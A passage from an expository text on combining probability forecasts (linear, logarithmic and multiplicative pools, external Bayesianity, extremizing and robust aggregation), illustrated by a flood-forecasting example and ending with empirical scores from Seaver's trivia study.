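where c again makes the probabilities add up to one. Only the ratios matter, so likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.2 have the same effect as 3 and 1. The likelihood form of external Bayesianity requires the two orders to agree for every L that the forecasters share. It includes the event form as a special case, in which L is one for outcomes inside the event and zero for those outside.

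Ana and Ben can disagree by any amount about the probability of a flood, but they have to agree on the strength of the evidence, which may depend on the list of outcomes. On the original list, both assign a high reading a likelihood of one under the two high-gauge outcomes and zero under the low-gauge outcome. If the list had only "flood" and "no flood", Ana would consider a high reading 3.5 times as likely with a flood as without one, and Ben about 5.4 times. An agent that had stored only the log pool's probability of 0.186 for a flood would then have no shared likelihood with which to update it.

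Evidence can also be uncertain, as when Ana and Ben both see the gauge through fog. *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity* (Wagner, 2010) shows that externally Bayesian rules handle this case too, provided everyone describes the evidence by how much it changes the odds. If Ana and Ben treat what they saw as tripling the odds of a high gauge, the log pool gives the same answer whether they update before or after pooling. If they instead agree to set their probability of a high gauge to 0.9, the order matters. Updating first and then pooling gives a probability of about 0.84 for a high gauge and 0.42 for a flood, whereas pooling first and then setting the pool's probability of a high gauge to 0.9 gives 0.45 for a flood. An agent should therefore ask its forecasters how strong the evidence is, as well as for their updated probabilities.

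### Why the log pool agrees with itself

The proof for the log pool is short if one compares two outcomes, x and y, because the rescaling constants cancel. Shared evidence multiplies every forecaster's ratio of x to y by L(x)/L(y). The log pool raises each forecaster's ratio to the power of that forecaster's weight and multiplies the results, so

new pooled ratio = old pooled ratio × [L(x)/L(y)]^(w₁ + … + wₙ)

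The weights sum to one, so the exponent disappears and the pooled ratio is multiplied by L(x)/L(y). Applying Bayes' rule directly to the pool would multiply the ratio by the same factor. This is true for every pair of outcomes, and the ratios determine the probabilities, so updating the individual forecasts before pooling gives the same result as updating the pool.

In *A theory of Bayesian groups*, Dietrich proves that a pool multiplying powers of the probabilities counts public evidence as many times as its weights sum to. It therefore counts that evidence exactly once only if the weights sum to one. With two forecasters, the multiplicative pool's weights sum to two, so it counts public evidence twice.

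The engineer's report shows this. After the high reading, Ana's odds of a flood are 9 to 1 and Ben's are 1 to 9, so the log pool and the multiplicative pool both give even odds. The report triples everyone's odds, to 27 to 1 for Ana and 1 to 3 for Ben. The log pool of the new forecasts has odds of √(27 × 1/3) = 3, or a probability of 0.75, which is correct for evidence with a likelihood ratio of three. The multiplicative pool has odds of 27 × 1/3 = 9, or a probability of 0.90. With ten forecasters, one public report would multiply the multiplicative pool's odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

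Double counting can change what the agent does. Suppose the report had come before the gauge reading, and was three times as likely under a flood as under either other outcome. The multiplicative pool initially gave a flood a probability of 0.076. If the agent updated the pool, it would get a probability of 0.20 and do nothing, but if it pooled the updated forecasts, it would get 0.43 and lay sandbags.

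This fault does not show up in the event form, because the likelihoods there are all zero or one and squaring leaves both unchanged. That explains why some surveys classify every multiplicative rule as externally Bayesian. Elkin and Pettigrew do so, and they are correct under their definition, which covers only events, but Dietrich and List define the property for likelihoods. A reader who applied Elkin and Pettigrew's conclusion to Dietrich and List's definition would choose a rule that counts every public report once per forecaster.

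Conversely, Genest proved in 1984 that, under certain regularity conditions, the log pool with nonnegative weights that sum to one is the only rule that, for every shared likelihood, gives the same answer whether updating comes before or after pooling. *Composite Bayesian inference* (Roche, 2019) states the main restriction, which is that the pooled probability of an outcome may depend, apart from the rescaling, only on the forecasters' probabilities for that outcome.

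Dropping the restriction lets in other rules. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986) describe all of them in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*. Some let the weights depend on the forecasts, as long as no shared evidence would change those weights. Roche gives another, which picks one outcome as a reference and lets the weights differ for each of the others. The agent could then trust Ana more on floods than on high water without a flood. Dietrich and List consider the conditions that exclude such rules technical and not compelling in themselves. Dietrich's later paper derives the log pool from plainer conditions. The rule must handle events as well as likelihoods, respond continuously to the forecasts, and return equal probabilities when every forecaster does.

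### When averaging gives one answer

For the linear pool, the size of the gap between the two orders has a simple formula. With two forecasters, the first of whom has weight w,

updated pool − pool of updated forecasts = w(1 − w) × (their difference on E) × (their difference on X given E) ÷ (pooled probability of E)

For the river, the gap is 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 0.24, the difference between 0.74 and 0.50. The gap is zero only if one forecaster has all the weight, the two agree about E, or they agree about X given E. This is Madansky's theorem for two forecasters. Forecasters don't reliably agree in either of these ways, so a linear pool is externally Bayesian in general only if it is dictatorial, meaning that one forecaster has all the weight.

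Because the formula divides by the pooled probability of the evidence, rare events can cause large gaps even when the forecasters seem to disagree only slightly about them. If Ana had given the high gauge a probability of 0.10 and Ben 0.01, and each had kept the same views about the banks, the gap would be 0.33.

When there are three or more outcomes, only linear pools have both unanimity preservation and eventwise independence, so Madansky's theorem implies that no non-dictatorial pool can have those two properties and external Bayesianity as well. An agent therefore has to choose between guaranteeing that pooled probabilities stay the same however it divides the outcomes and guaranteeing that they stay the same whether it pools or updates first.

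The log pool's dependence on the list of outcomes becomes less of a problem as evidence comes in. Once the gauge reads high, the pool gives a flood a probability of 0.50 on every list that separates "flood" from "high gauge without a flood" and doesn't divide the high gauge any further. How the agent divided the low gauge no longer matters, because ruling out the low-gauge outcomes leaves the ratios among the others unchanged.

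An agent that averages forecasts can still update safely on some evidence. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Consensus in Motion* that linear pooling and updating give the same result in either order if the evidence concerns matters on which everyone already agrees, which they call the common ground. Bayes' rule divides each forecast by the probability of the evidence. If that probability is the same for everyone, dividing before averaging gives the same result as dividing afterwards.

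Suppose Ana and Ben had both taken their probability of a high gauge reading, 0.50, from the same published forecast. Ana's probability of a flood would then be 0.45 and Ben's 0.05. Their average is 0.25, which rises to 0.50 after a high reading. Averaging their individually updated probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, also gives 0.50.

For a single piece of news, this is the case in Madansky's theorem where the forecasters agree about E. Gordienko and colleagues extend it to news that arrives in stages, where agreement on each item separately isn't enough. Two people might both give a high gauge 0.50 and a storm upstream 0.50, while one thinks they go together and the other thinks they don't. After a high reading they would disagree about the storm, and news of it would open the gap again. Gordienko and colleagues therefore also require agreement about combinations, and show that this agreement holds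 after every update. In their example, people agree about the strain of an ageing population and about tax revenue, but not about immigration policy. Averaging works for news on the first two subjects. The result doesn't help with news people disagreed about beforehand, like the gauge reading, which is the news an agent most needs to handle well.

### Moving weight to the better predictor

Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that pooling and updating should give the same result in either order. In their example, Daniel and Fang are equally expert about horse racing, so their forecasts for today's race start with equal weight. Daniel thinks it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. Both then read in the newspaper that Sugar won. Daniel now has the better record, and Elkin and Pettigrew think his forecast for today should get more weight. If so, it is a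 mistake to pool the updated forecasts with the old weights, and a rule that uses fixed weights to get the same result in either order has the same defect.

The linear pool makes the adjustment automatically if the agent updates the pool. Write P and Q for the two forecasters, with weights w and 1 − w. The updated pool's probability of X is

[wP(X and E) + (1 − w)Q(X and E)] ÷ [wP(E) + (1 − w)Q(E)]

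Since P(X and E) equals P(E) × P(X given E), and likewise for Q, this is a weighted average of the two updated forecasts. The first forecaster's new weight is

w′ = wP(E) ÷ [wP(E) + (1 − w)Q(E)]

Raiffa published this rule in 1968. It multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability they gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Ana gave the high gauge a probability of 0.80 and Ben gave it 0.20, so their weights change from 0.5 each to 0.8 and 0.2. The new average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which is what the agent got by updating the pool.

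The rule looks natural if a weight is the probability that a forecaster's whole view is correct. Raiffa's formula is then Bayes' rule applied to the question of whom to believe. But it gives Ana more weight on the banks because she was right about the water. As with Bill's forecasts of rain and coins, this makes sense only if skill at one extends to the other. The rule also doesn't suit weights that the agent set equal out of fairness to its principals, since Ben would lose three fifths of his weight because it rained.

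The log pool has the opposite weakness because it doesn't raise Ana's weight for expecting the high reading. The agent can raise her weight separately, but then updating the old pool no longer gives the same answer as pooling the updated forecasts with the new weights.

Raiffa's rule also requires a record of the probability each person gave the evidence before it arrived. After the reading, Ana reports 0.9 and Ben 0.1, but no one can tell from those figures who had expected the high gauge. If Ana had instead given the high gauge 0.20 and Ben 0.80, with the same views about the banks as before, they would still report 0.9 and 0.1, but Raiffa's weights would be 0.2 and 0.8 and the pool would be 0.26 instead of 0.74. A formula that uses only the current reports would give the same result in both cases, so it can't match Raiffa's rule.

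Dietrich proves a more general result about rules that use only the forecasters' current probabilities, respond to them continuously, and give every outcome the same probability when all the forecasters do. If there are more than two outcomes and such a rule handles public events consistently, it must multiply powers of the probabilities. The theorem covers linear pools whose weights vary with the current forecasts, so an agent can't repair averaging by changing the formula for the weights unless the new formula also depends on the past. Dietrich calls the failure "a death penalty for the averaging rule", although only for those who accept that groups should follow Bayes' rule and that their opinions should depend only on the members' present opinions. Raiffa's rule avoids the problem by giving up the second condition.

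Keeping the memory is easy when the evidence was on the list. The agent either stores the first pool and updates it, or stores the weights, multiplies each by the probability that forecaster gave to the news, and rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose the likelihood of the engineer's report is 0.6 with a flood and 0.2 without. Ana's forecast then implies a probability of 0.56 for the report, and Ben's implies 0.24. Their weights go from 0.8 and 0.2 to about 0.90 and 0.10, and the pool rises from 0.74 to about 0.90. Keeping the memory is harder when the news is a surprise and the forecasters don't share a likelihood, because someone must reconstruct the probability each would have given it.

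A pool that returns a set of probabilities avoids both the need for memory and the conflict. Stewart and Ojea Quintana show in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning* that the order of pooling and updating doesn't matter if the pool contains every weighted average of the forecasts and the agent updates each one. Raiffa's rule changes the weights attached to each average, but the set still contains all the weights from zero to one. For Ana and Ben, the flood's range is 0.1 to 0.9 in either order, which is wide enough to cover all three of the agent's options.

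### Evidence that only some have heard

So far Ana and Ben have learned everything together. Dietrich sorts evidence into six cases, by who learns it (everyone, exactly one person or any part of the group) and by whether it is an event on the list. The table shows which rules treat each kind of evidence as Bayes' rule would, assuming that at least one outcome gets a positive probability from everyone. Every rule in the table multiplies powers of the probabilities.

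| Who learns it | Event on the list | Evidence not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | At least one weight above zero | Weights sum to one (the log pool) |
| One person | All weights above zero | Every weight is one (the multiplicative pool) |
| Any part of the group | All weights above zero | No rule |

An event that only one forecaster observes causes little trouble for the log pool. If only Ana sees the gauge, her forecast becomes 0.9, 0.1 and 0, while Ben's stays the same. The log pool then assigns probability zero to a low gauge reading and 0.50 to a flood, as it would if both had seen the gauge. The linear pool still assigns 0.40 to a low reading, even though Ana has ruled it out. The log pool's sensitivity to zeros is useful here, provided Ana has read the gauge correctly.

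Evidence that isn't on the list is harder to handle because the right pool depends on who has heard it. If only Ana hears the engineer's report, her odds of a flood rise from 9 to 27 and Ben's stay at one ninth. The multiplicative pool's odds rise to 3, a probability of 0.75, which is correct. The log pool's odds rise only to √3, a probability of about 0.63, so it gives the report too little weight. If both hear the report, the log pool's odds rise to 3, as they should, but the multiplicative pool's rise to 9 because it counts the report twice.

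No pooling rule can both count private evidence in full and count public evidence only once. Suppose a report triples the odds of anyone who hears it, and Ana hears it an hour before Ben. If the rule counts the report as private evidence each time, the pooled odds triple twice and end up nine times as high. If it counts the report once as public evidence, they end up three times as high. But Ana and Ben finish with the same forecasts whether the report is treated as private or public, so the rule has to return the same pooled odds.

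Dietrich traces the problem to lists of outcomes that leave out relevant evidence. The agent could instead list each outcome with and without the engineer's report, which makes the report an event. If Ana and Ben accept the likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.2, the log pool then gives a flood a probability of 0.75 after the report, whether Ana alone heard it or both did. But the agent would have to think of the report in advance, and forecasters can't give probabilities for everything they might hear. Dietrich adds that people almost never learn exactly the same thing, since even two people who watch a car arrive see it from slightly different angles.

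### Checking the order

Before deciding whether to evacuate, the agent should calculate the forecast both ways, by pooling and then updating, and by updating and then pooling. That requires the forecasts from before the news, the weights at the time, and a record of who had heard what. If the answers differ under the log pool, either its weights don't sum to one, a forecaster hasn't heard the news, or the forecasters disagree about how strong it is. The size of the change in the odds helps to identify the cause. If a report should triple the odds, a ninefold rise suggests that the agent has counted it twice, and a rise by a factor of only 1.7 suggests that one of two equally weighted forecasters has missed it.

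If the answers differ under the linear pool, the agent has to decide whether Ana's success with the gauge should give her forecast about the banks more weight. If it should, the agent keeps the 0.74 and the weights that go with it. A forecast that changes without any news is the clearest sign that the agent has lost track of those weights. For example, an agent might evacuate at 0.74 and ask Ana and Ben again an hour later. If it then averages their unchanged answers with equal weights, it will get 0.50 and call off the evacuation.

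## Allowing for how much evidence the forecasters share

Suppose the agent asks Ana and Ben about a second river, and each puts the probability of a flood there at 0.70. If both relied on the same rainfall report, 0.70 is the sensible pooled figure, but if Ana read the report while Ben inspected the banks, the agent should probably use a higher one. Any rule that uses only the two forecasts gives the same figure in both cases.

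### Dividing out the starting point

Dietrich (2010), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, shows that the agent can manage with one more figure from each forecaster, the probability they would have given before they saw their private evidence. In the simplest case, Ana and Ben began with the same probability, called the prior, and each applied Bayes' rule to evidence of their own. Ana's odds are then the prior odds multiplied by the strength of her evidence, so the agent can recover that strength by dividing her odds by the prior odds. It can do the same for Ben. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, their strengths multiply:

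pooled odds = prior odds × (Ana's odds ÷ prior odds) × (Ben's odds ÷ prior odds)

Each additional forecaster adds another factor of the same kind, and the result depends heavily on the prior. A probability of 0.70 means odds of 7 to 3.

| Prior | Each one's evidence multiplies the odds by | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5.4 | 0.93 |
| 0.50 | 2.3 | 0.84 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

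A higher prior leads to a lower answer because the forecasts stay at 0.70 throughout. The higher the prior, the weaker the evidence for a flood that Ana and Ben must have found to reach that forecast. With a prior of 0.90, both must have found evidence against a flood.

Independence given the outcome means that once somebody knows whether the flood comes, learning Ana's evidence would not help them predict Ben's. Dietrich does not require unconditional independence, because two pieces of evidence that both point to a flood will normally be correlated. The forecasters also don't have to describe their evidence, which helps when it is a trained observer's impression of a river bank.

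For the original river, whether the agent acts depends on the prior. If flood and no flood are the only outcomes and the prior is 0.50, the formula gives a flood probability of about 0.05. If Ana and Ben both started from a record of one flood in ten such seasons, Ana's evidence multiplied the odds by about 23 and Ben's divided them by about 5.4. The formula then gives 0.32, and the agent lays sandbags, as it would for any prior below about 0.14. Ben's 0.02 implies much weaker evidence against a flood when the prior is 0.10 than when it is 0.50.

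If the forecasters started from different priors, Dietrich divides each one's current probabilities by their own prior and multiplies the results together with a prior for the group. The group's prior can be a log pool of the individual priors, since these rest on shared information. This procedure works for the engineer's report from the last section. If only Ana hears it, her odds of a flood triple but her prior doesn't change, so the group's odds, which were even after the high reading, rise to 3 to 1. Once Ben hears it too, the report is shared information, so the agent updates both priors as well as both forecasts, and the group's odds are still 3 to 1. But somebody has to keep track of which evidence has become public, and an agent that forgot to update the priors would get 9 to 1.

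### Shared, private and partly shared

Dietrich and List draw a similar distinction by asking which conditions are reasonable in each case. When all members of a panel have the same information, unanimity preservation and external Bayesianity are both reasonable, and the log pool satisfies both. Neither condition is compelling when the members have separate evidence. For example, if each member's evidence has raised their probability from a much lower prior to 0.9, the pooled probability should be above 0.9.

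For private evidence they propose a different condition, individualwise Bayesianity, which requires evidence to have the same effect whether one forecaster learns it before pooling or the agent applies it to the pool afterwards. Only multiplicative pools satisfy this. The proof starts from the fact that any forecast is what a person with uniform probabilities would reach on seeing evidence whose likelihoods are proportional to that forecast. The condition therefore lets the agent replace Ana's forecast with a uniform one and apply her evidence to the pool instead, which multiplies the pool by her probabilities. Doing this for every forecaster gives the product of all the forecasts, multiplied by whatever the rule returns when every forecast is uniform.

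The last factor depends on the prior. If nobody has private evidence, all n forecasters report the prior and the pool should return it, so the factor has to cancel n − 1 of the n copies of the prior. This gives Dietrich's formula. The plain multiplicative pool, which lacks this factor, is therefore right only when the prior is uniform, and a uniform prior rarely describes floods well.

Most groups fall between these cases, because some evidence reaches several members but not all. For example, three jurors start from even odds on a defendant's guilt. One heard the first witness, another heard the second, and the third heard both. Each witness's testimony triples the odds of guilt, and each juror also noticed something the others didn't that doubles them. The jurors' odds are then 6, 6 and 18 to 1. Multiplying them gives 648 to 1, but the evidence supports only 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 to 1,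 because the product counts each witness twice.

Dietrich would ask each pair who heard the same witness what odds their common information supports. Both pairs answer 3 to 1, and dividing 648 by 3 × 3 gives the correct 72. A group of n people has 2ⁿ − 1 possible subgroups, so the method is practical only when few subgroups share information, as on a climate panel whose physicists, biologists and meteorologists each have some information in common. It is usually easier to let everyone hear both witnesses and then ask again.

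### Going beyond the range of the forecasts

A pooled forecast can reasonably be higher than every individual forecast, although many people expect it to stay between the lowest and the highest, as a linear pool always does. In Christensen's standard example, two doctors are 97 and 96 per cent confident that the same dose is right. Averaging would make the first doctor less confident on learning that the colleague agrees. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) explains why this is wrong. If the colleague is more likely to report 0.96 when the dose is right than when it is wrong, the report is evidence that the dose is right, and Bayes' rule raises the first doctor's probability whatever it was before.

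Their rule, Upco, uses the multiplicative pool to revise one person's opinion rather than to represent a group's. It makes the doctors about 99.9 per cent confident that the dose is right. Upco agrees with Bayes' rule if the first doctor thinks the chance of a report q is proportional to q when the dose is right and to 1 − q when it is wrong. If the colleague rounds to the nearest tenth, for example, a report of 0.9 has a probability of 9/55 when the dose is right and 1/55 when it is wrong. A report of q then multiplies the first doctor's odds by q/(1 − q), the colleague's own odds.

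This makes 0.5 the neutral report, and Easwaran and colleagues adjust it when background knowledge requires. For example, three friends in Southern California, where four days in five are sunny, might each give sunshine on Saturday a probability of 0.8 without having looked at a weather forecast. Plain Upco combines their reports into a probability of 0.98. Dividing out the shared base rate gives 0.8, as Dietrich's formula would.

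The agent needs to know whether its forecasters could be wrong for the same reason, and forecasters who share evidence may not be. The two doctors have presumably read the same chart, which on Dietrich and List's division calls for the log pool and a figure between 96 and 97 per cent. But their remaining doubt is about slips in their own calculations, and a slip by one does not make a slip by the other more likely. If both doctors had instead relied on the same misprinted dosage table, 99.9 per cent would be far too high.

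Pooling can go wrong just as easily when forecasters share no evidence. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and every bias is initially equally likely. Ana and Ben watch eight different tosses each, both see six heads, and both give heads on the next toss a probability of 0.70. They started from 0.50 and share no evidence, so the common-prior formula gives 0.84. But someone who had watched all sixteen tosses would give 13/18, or about 0.72. The formula does not apply because both sets of tosses are evidence about the coin's bias, so they are not independent given the result of the next toss. The agent should instead multiply Ana's and Ben's probabilities for each possible bias and work out the probability for the next toss from those. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains that Upco, when applied to opinions about chances, effectively adds one person's evidence to another's.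 Much forecasting is like this. For example, two people who estimate how often a river floods may use entirely separate records, and their combined evidence may still justify a figure close to the one they agree on.

Pettigrew and Weisberg defend Upco on other grounds, arguing that the order in which a person consults her sources should not matter. Suppose a voter gives probabilities of 0.3 to candidates X and Y both winning, 0.1 to only X, 0.2 to only Y and 0.4 to neither. One columnist gives X 0.8, and another gives Y 0.6. After each column, she pools the columnist's figure for the candidate with her own. She then adjusts her other opinions by Jeffrey conditionalization, without changing her probabilities conditional on that candidate winning or losing. With Upco, she ends up giving Y about 0.72 whichever column she reads first. If she averages the figures instead, she gives Y 0.59 after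 reading about X first and 0.63 after reading about Y first.

Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that, among rules that use only the two columnists' figures and meet four conditions, only Upco guarantees a single answer. The rule must treat both columnists alike, respond continuously, return 0.5 when both say 0.5, and rise with one columnist's figure when the other's is 0.5. Pettigrew and Weisberg do not claim that Upco is always the best rule. The guarantee holds whatever the columnists have read, so it doesn't show that multiplying is right. If both relied on the same poll, Upco would still give one answer in either order, but it would count the poll twice.

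### Treating forecasts as data

All these formulas are shortcuts for a more general method, supra-Bayesian pooling, which Morris introduced in 1974. The agent treats the forecasts as data and asks how probable they are under each outcome. Suppose that in 4 per cent of flood seasons and 1 per cent of others, Ana says 0.72 while Ben says 0.02. This pair of reports then multiplies the odds of a flood by four, which raises a prior of 0.10 to 0.31. The method allows for overlap, bias and differences in skill all at once, because each affects how often a given pair of reports turns up.

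It also requires the agent to have a probability for every possible set of reports under every outcome. Easwaran and colleagues count over 300,000 combinations for four outcomes and two forecasters who report in steps of 0.1. They add that nobody has such probabilities ready for a forecaster they have just met. A group would also have to agree on these probabilities, which Dietrich suspects could be a harder pooling problem than the original one.

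*Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2020) describes a setting in which the log pool (there called geometric) gives the supra-Bayesian answer without this work. Everyone starts from the same prior, learns for certain that some outcomes are false, and reports a probability for every outcome. Everyone also knows what each of the others might have learned. Suppose four suspects start out equally likely. One detective rules out the fourth, and another rules out the second and third, so anyone with both findings would be certain that the first suspect did it. The log pool gives that answer, because it rules out an outcome if even one forecaster gives it zero probability. The linear pool gives the first suspect a probability of only 0.42.

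If several suspects remain, their probabilities have the same ratios in every report as in the prior, and a weighted geometric mean preserves those ratios. The weights can be any nonzero numbers that sum to one. Baccelli and Stewart prove that no other pool always matches the supra-Bayesian answer in this setting.

This is compatible with Dietrich and List's advice to multiply when evidence is private, because the detectives' findings only rule suspects out, without favouring one remaining suspect over another. If two suspects remained and the prior favoured the first by 3 to 1, both detectives would report 3 to 1. Multiplying their reports would count the prior twice and give 9 to 1, while Dietrich's formula would divide one copy out and return 3 to 1. The engineer's report is different because it makes a flood more likely without ruling anything out, and the log pool undercounts such evidence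 when only one person has it. Baccelli and Stewart's argument depends on forecasters giving some outcomes zero probability, so it applies best to long, detailed lists of outcomes. An agent that asks only about flood or no flood will seldom see a zero.

### Extremizing

An agent that thinks its forecasters have partly separate evidence can use something between the log pool and the multiplicative pool. Extremizing multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor a, which is greater than one:

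new log-odds = a × pooled log-odds

Multiplying the log pool's log odds by a factor a is the same as raising its odds to the power a. When two forecasters both say 0.70, a factor of 1.5 gives 0.78 and a factor of 2 gives 0.84. With n equally weighted forecasters, a factor of 1 leaves the log pool unchanged and a factor of n turns it into the multiplicative pool. The factor is roughly a guess at how many separate bodies of evidence the group has.

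Linear pools need a correction like this even if every forecaster is calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated unless the forecasts always agree. Suppose floods come in half of all seasons. Ana and Ben are calibrated, use independent evidence, and each give a flood probability of either 0.70 or 0.30. When both give 0.70, their average is also 0.70, but a flood follows 84 per cent of the time.

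The general result takes a few lines. Write p and q for the two forecasts, m for their average with weights w and 1 − w, and y for the outcome, which is one if the event happens and zero otherwise. If the first forecaster is calibrated, the average of y × p over many occasions equals the average of p², and likewise for q. A calibrated pool would satisfy the same equation for m. Expanding m² gives instead

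average of y × m − average of m² = w(1 − w) × average of (p − q)²

The right-hand side is positive whenever both forecasters have some weight and sometimes disagree. The event's frequency therefore rises faster overall than the pool's figures, so the pool is too cautious. The proof holds however much evidence the forecasters share, but it does not give the factor that would correct the pool.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues gave two reasons in 2014 for making average forecasts more extreme. First, random errors near the ends of the probability scale pull the average towards 0.5. If the evidence supports 0.95 and forecasters err by one unit of log-odds in either direction, they say 0.98 or 0.87, which average 0.93. Taking the median or averaging the log-odds largely avoids this effect. Second, each forecaster rightly stays nearer 0.5 to allow for what they do not know, but someone else in the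 group may know it. This second reason also applies to the median and the average of log-odds.

However much extremizing improves real forecasts, it can go badly wrong when the prior probability is not 0.50. Suppose floods come in one season in ten, and Ana and Ben, on separate evidence, each say 0.30. Both have moved up from 0.10, so the common-prior formula gives 0.62, and the agent should evacuate. Extremizing with a factor of 2 instead gives 0.16, and the agent does nothing.

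Extremizing also counts public evidence more than once, because the forecasters' exponents now sum to a. Suppose two forecasters at even odds read a public report that triples the odds of a flood. The pool should rise to 0.75, but with a factor of 1.5 it rises to 0.84. The agent can avoid both problems by extremizing only the distance from a baseline, the probability that public information supports:

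new log-odds = baseline log-odds + a × (pooled log-odds − baseline log-odds)

It then updates the baseline whenever public news arrives. If a equals the number of forecasters and the baseline is their common prior, this is Dietrich's formula again.

### When nobody knows the overlap

Sometimes the agent has two forecasts of an event and cannot find out what evidence they are based on. For this case, Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017), in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, look for the rule with the lowest regret. They compare each rule with an expert who sees all the evidence and knows how it arises. A rule's regret is the largest amount by which its expected squared error can exceed the expert's in any situation the agent considers possible.

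If the forecasters' evidence can be related in any way, no rule can guarantee a regret below 0.25, and an agent can guarantee 0.25 by ignoring the forecasters and always forecasting 0.50. In the worst case, two fair coins are flipped, each forecaster sees a different one, and the event happens if the coins differ. Both forecasters have to say 0.50, although the two results together determine whether the event happens.

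The guarantees improve greatly once the agent can assume something about the overlap.

| What the agent assumes | Rule | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always say 0.50 | 0.25 |
| One forecaster has all the other's evidence and perhaps more | Plain average | 0.0625 |
| One forecaster has all the other's evidence and perhaps more | Best possible rule | 0.0225 |
| Evidence is independent given the outcome | Common-prior formula, with the average forecast as the prior | 0.0260 |

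The plain average does worst when one forecaster knows nothing and says 0.50 while the other knows the answer, because it is then always 0.25 away from the truth. Following the more extreme forecast does not fix this, because its regret is at least 0.071. The rule in the last row estimates the prior from the forecasts. For two forecasts of 0.70, it estimates a prior of 0.70 and returns 0.70. For the original river forecasts, it estimates a prior of 0.37 and returns 0.08, so the agent does nothing.

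For independent evidence, no rule can guarantee less than about 0.0225, and later work has come close to that limit. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, use an algorithm to find a nearly optimal rule. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, get below 0.0226 with an explicit formula that combines log-odds, although they found its worst case by numerical search. When the evidence bears only on how likely the event is, as with the coin of unknown bias, their rule guarantees 0.0255, while the earlier rules they tested all exceed 0.03.

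A regret of 0.0226 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.15 in the worst case, which is tolerable for a pair of forecasters. But Arieli and colleagues show that the best possible regret returns to 0.25 as the number of forecasters with independent evidence of the same kind grows. An agent that knew the prior could match the omniscient expert from the forecasts alone, so asking forecasters for their starting probability can help more than finding a better formula.

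### Estimating the overlap

The agent should therefore begin by asking what each forecaster would have said before looking into this case, then what evidence they looked at and who else looked at it. Several reports may rest on one rain gauge, and a list of documents may not show this. It helps to ask which fact would change the forecast most if it turned out to be false. The agent also needs to know whether the forecasters saw one another's figures, whether they used the same method, and whether their evidence concerns this flood or only how often floods happen. Even separate sources can have correlated errors. Neyman imagines a medical test that is more likely to give a false positive when another test has given one, so a doctor who treated the two as independent would overreact to two positive results.

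Suppose Ana and Ben both say they started from the record of one flood in ten seasons, and then Ana studied rainfall upstream while Ben surveyed the banks. If the agent is satisfied that these sources are independent given the outcome, it can use 0.32 and lay sandbags. If Ana and Ben instead read the same survey differently, the log pool's 0.19 is better justified, and the agent does nothing.

A mistake about how much evidence the forecasters share will show in the agent's calibration. If it doubled the log-odds when the evidence was all shared, events to which it gave 0.90 will happen about 75 per cent of the time, and events to which it gave 0.10 about 25 per cent. If it averaged when the evidence was private and the prior was 0.50, floods will follow about 84 per cent of the time when both forecasters said 0.70. Cases where the forecasters agree like this are the best test, because averaging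 and multiplying then give clearly different answers. With fifty such cases, chance typically moves the observed share by about six percentage points, so the agent could usually tell 84 per cent from 70. An agent that extremized away from 0.50 when events were rare will find that many events it called unlikely happen. Public news provides a quicker check. If a report that everyone has read moves the pool's odds by a larger factor than it moved any forecaster's, the agent is counting the report more than once.

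## Which rules have scored best on human forecasts

An agent with no record of its own can start by looking at how the rules have scored on other people's forecasts. Most comparisons use questions with two possible answers, where the log pool averages log-odds. The log pool has usually scored better than the linear pool, and extremizing has usually improved both. But the gaps are small, and the extremizing factor that worked best varies a good deal between groups of forecasters.

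### Trivia questions

Seaver (1978), in *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals*, tested three rules on ten groups of four people, mostly graduate students at the University of Southern California and their friends. (Some accounts count eleven groups, but the eleventh only replaced one of the ten in a later session.) For each of 100 general-knowledge questions, group members privately chose the more likely of two answers and gave a probability that it was right. On 80 of the questions, they then exchanged views and forecast again. The exchanges ranged from written notes to arguing until they agreed.

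The table converts Seaver's scores to Brier scores. They are the full sum, so a person who always answers 0.50 scores 0.50.

| Equal weights | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual | 0.506 | 0.459 |
| Linear pool | 0.438 | 0.423 |
| Log pool | 0.430 | 0.443 |
| Multiplicative pool | 0.505 | 0.551 |

Before discussion, averaging the forecasts improved on the typical individual by 0.068, and replacing the linear pool with the log pool added only 0.008. Part of the first gain was guaranteed, because the Brier score of an average forecast is never worse than the average of the individual Brier scores. Seaver found no significant overall difference between the linear and log pools.

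The multiplicative pool did no better than answering 0.50 to every question. Seaver also tried exponents that summed to between 1, which is the log pool, and 10. A sum of 1, which means no extremizing, scored best. Seaver concluded that the group members had little independent information.

Overconfidence could have produced the same result. A calibrated forecaster who says p expects a Brier score of 2p(1 − p), which is never above 0.50, yet the average individual scored 0.506. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives 2/k as the right extremizing factor for two forecasters who have separate evidence but both exaggerate their log-odds by a factor k. If each doubles their log-odds, their pooled forecast therefore needs no extremizing, even though they share no evidence.

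Discussion made the forecasts more extreme and less well calibrated. When all four members had picked the same answer, 58 per cent of their forecasts became more extreme afterwards. Seaver suggests that people treated one another's answers as new evidence, when much of the evidence behind them was the same. They had in effect already extremized their own forecasts, so an agent that then multiplied the forecasts together made the calibration worse.

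One later explanation for the near tie between the linear and log pools is that all the forecasts lay between 5 and 95 per cent. Seaver set no such limit, and the subjects' payoff sheet included 0.99 and complete certainty. But moderate forecasts do make the two rules hard to tell apart. Suppose three people give an event 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, and a fourth disagrees.

| Fourth forecast | Linear pool | Log pool |
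|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
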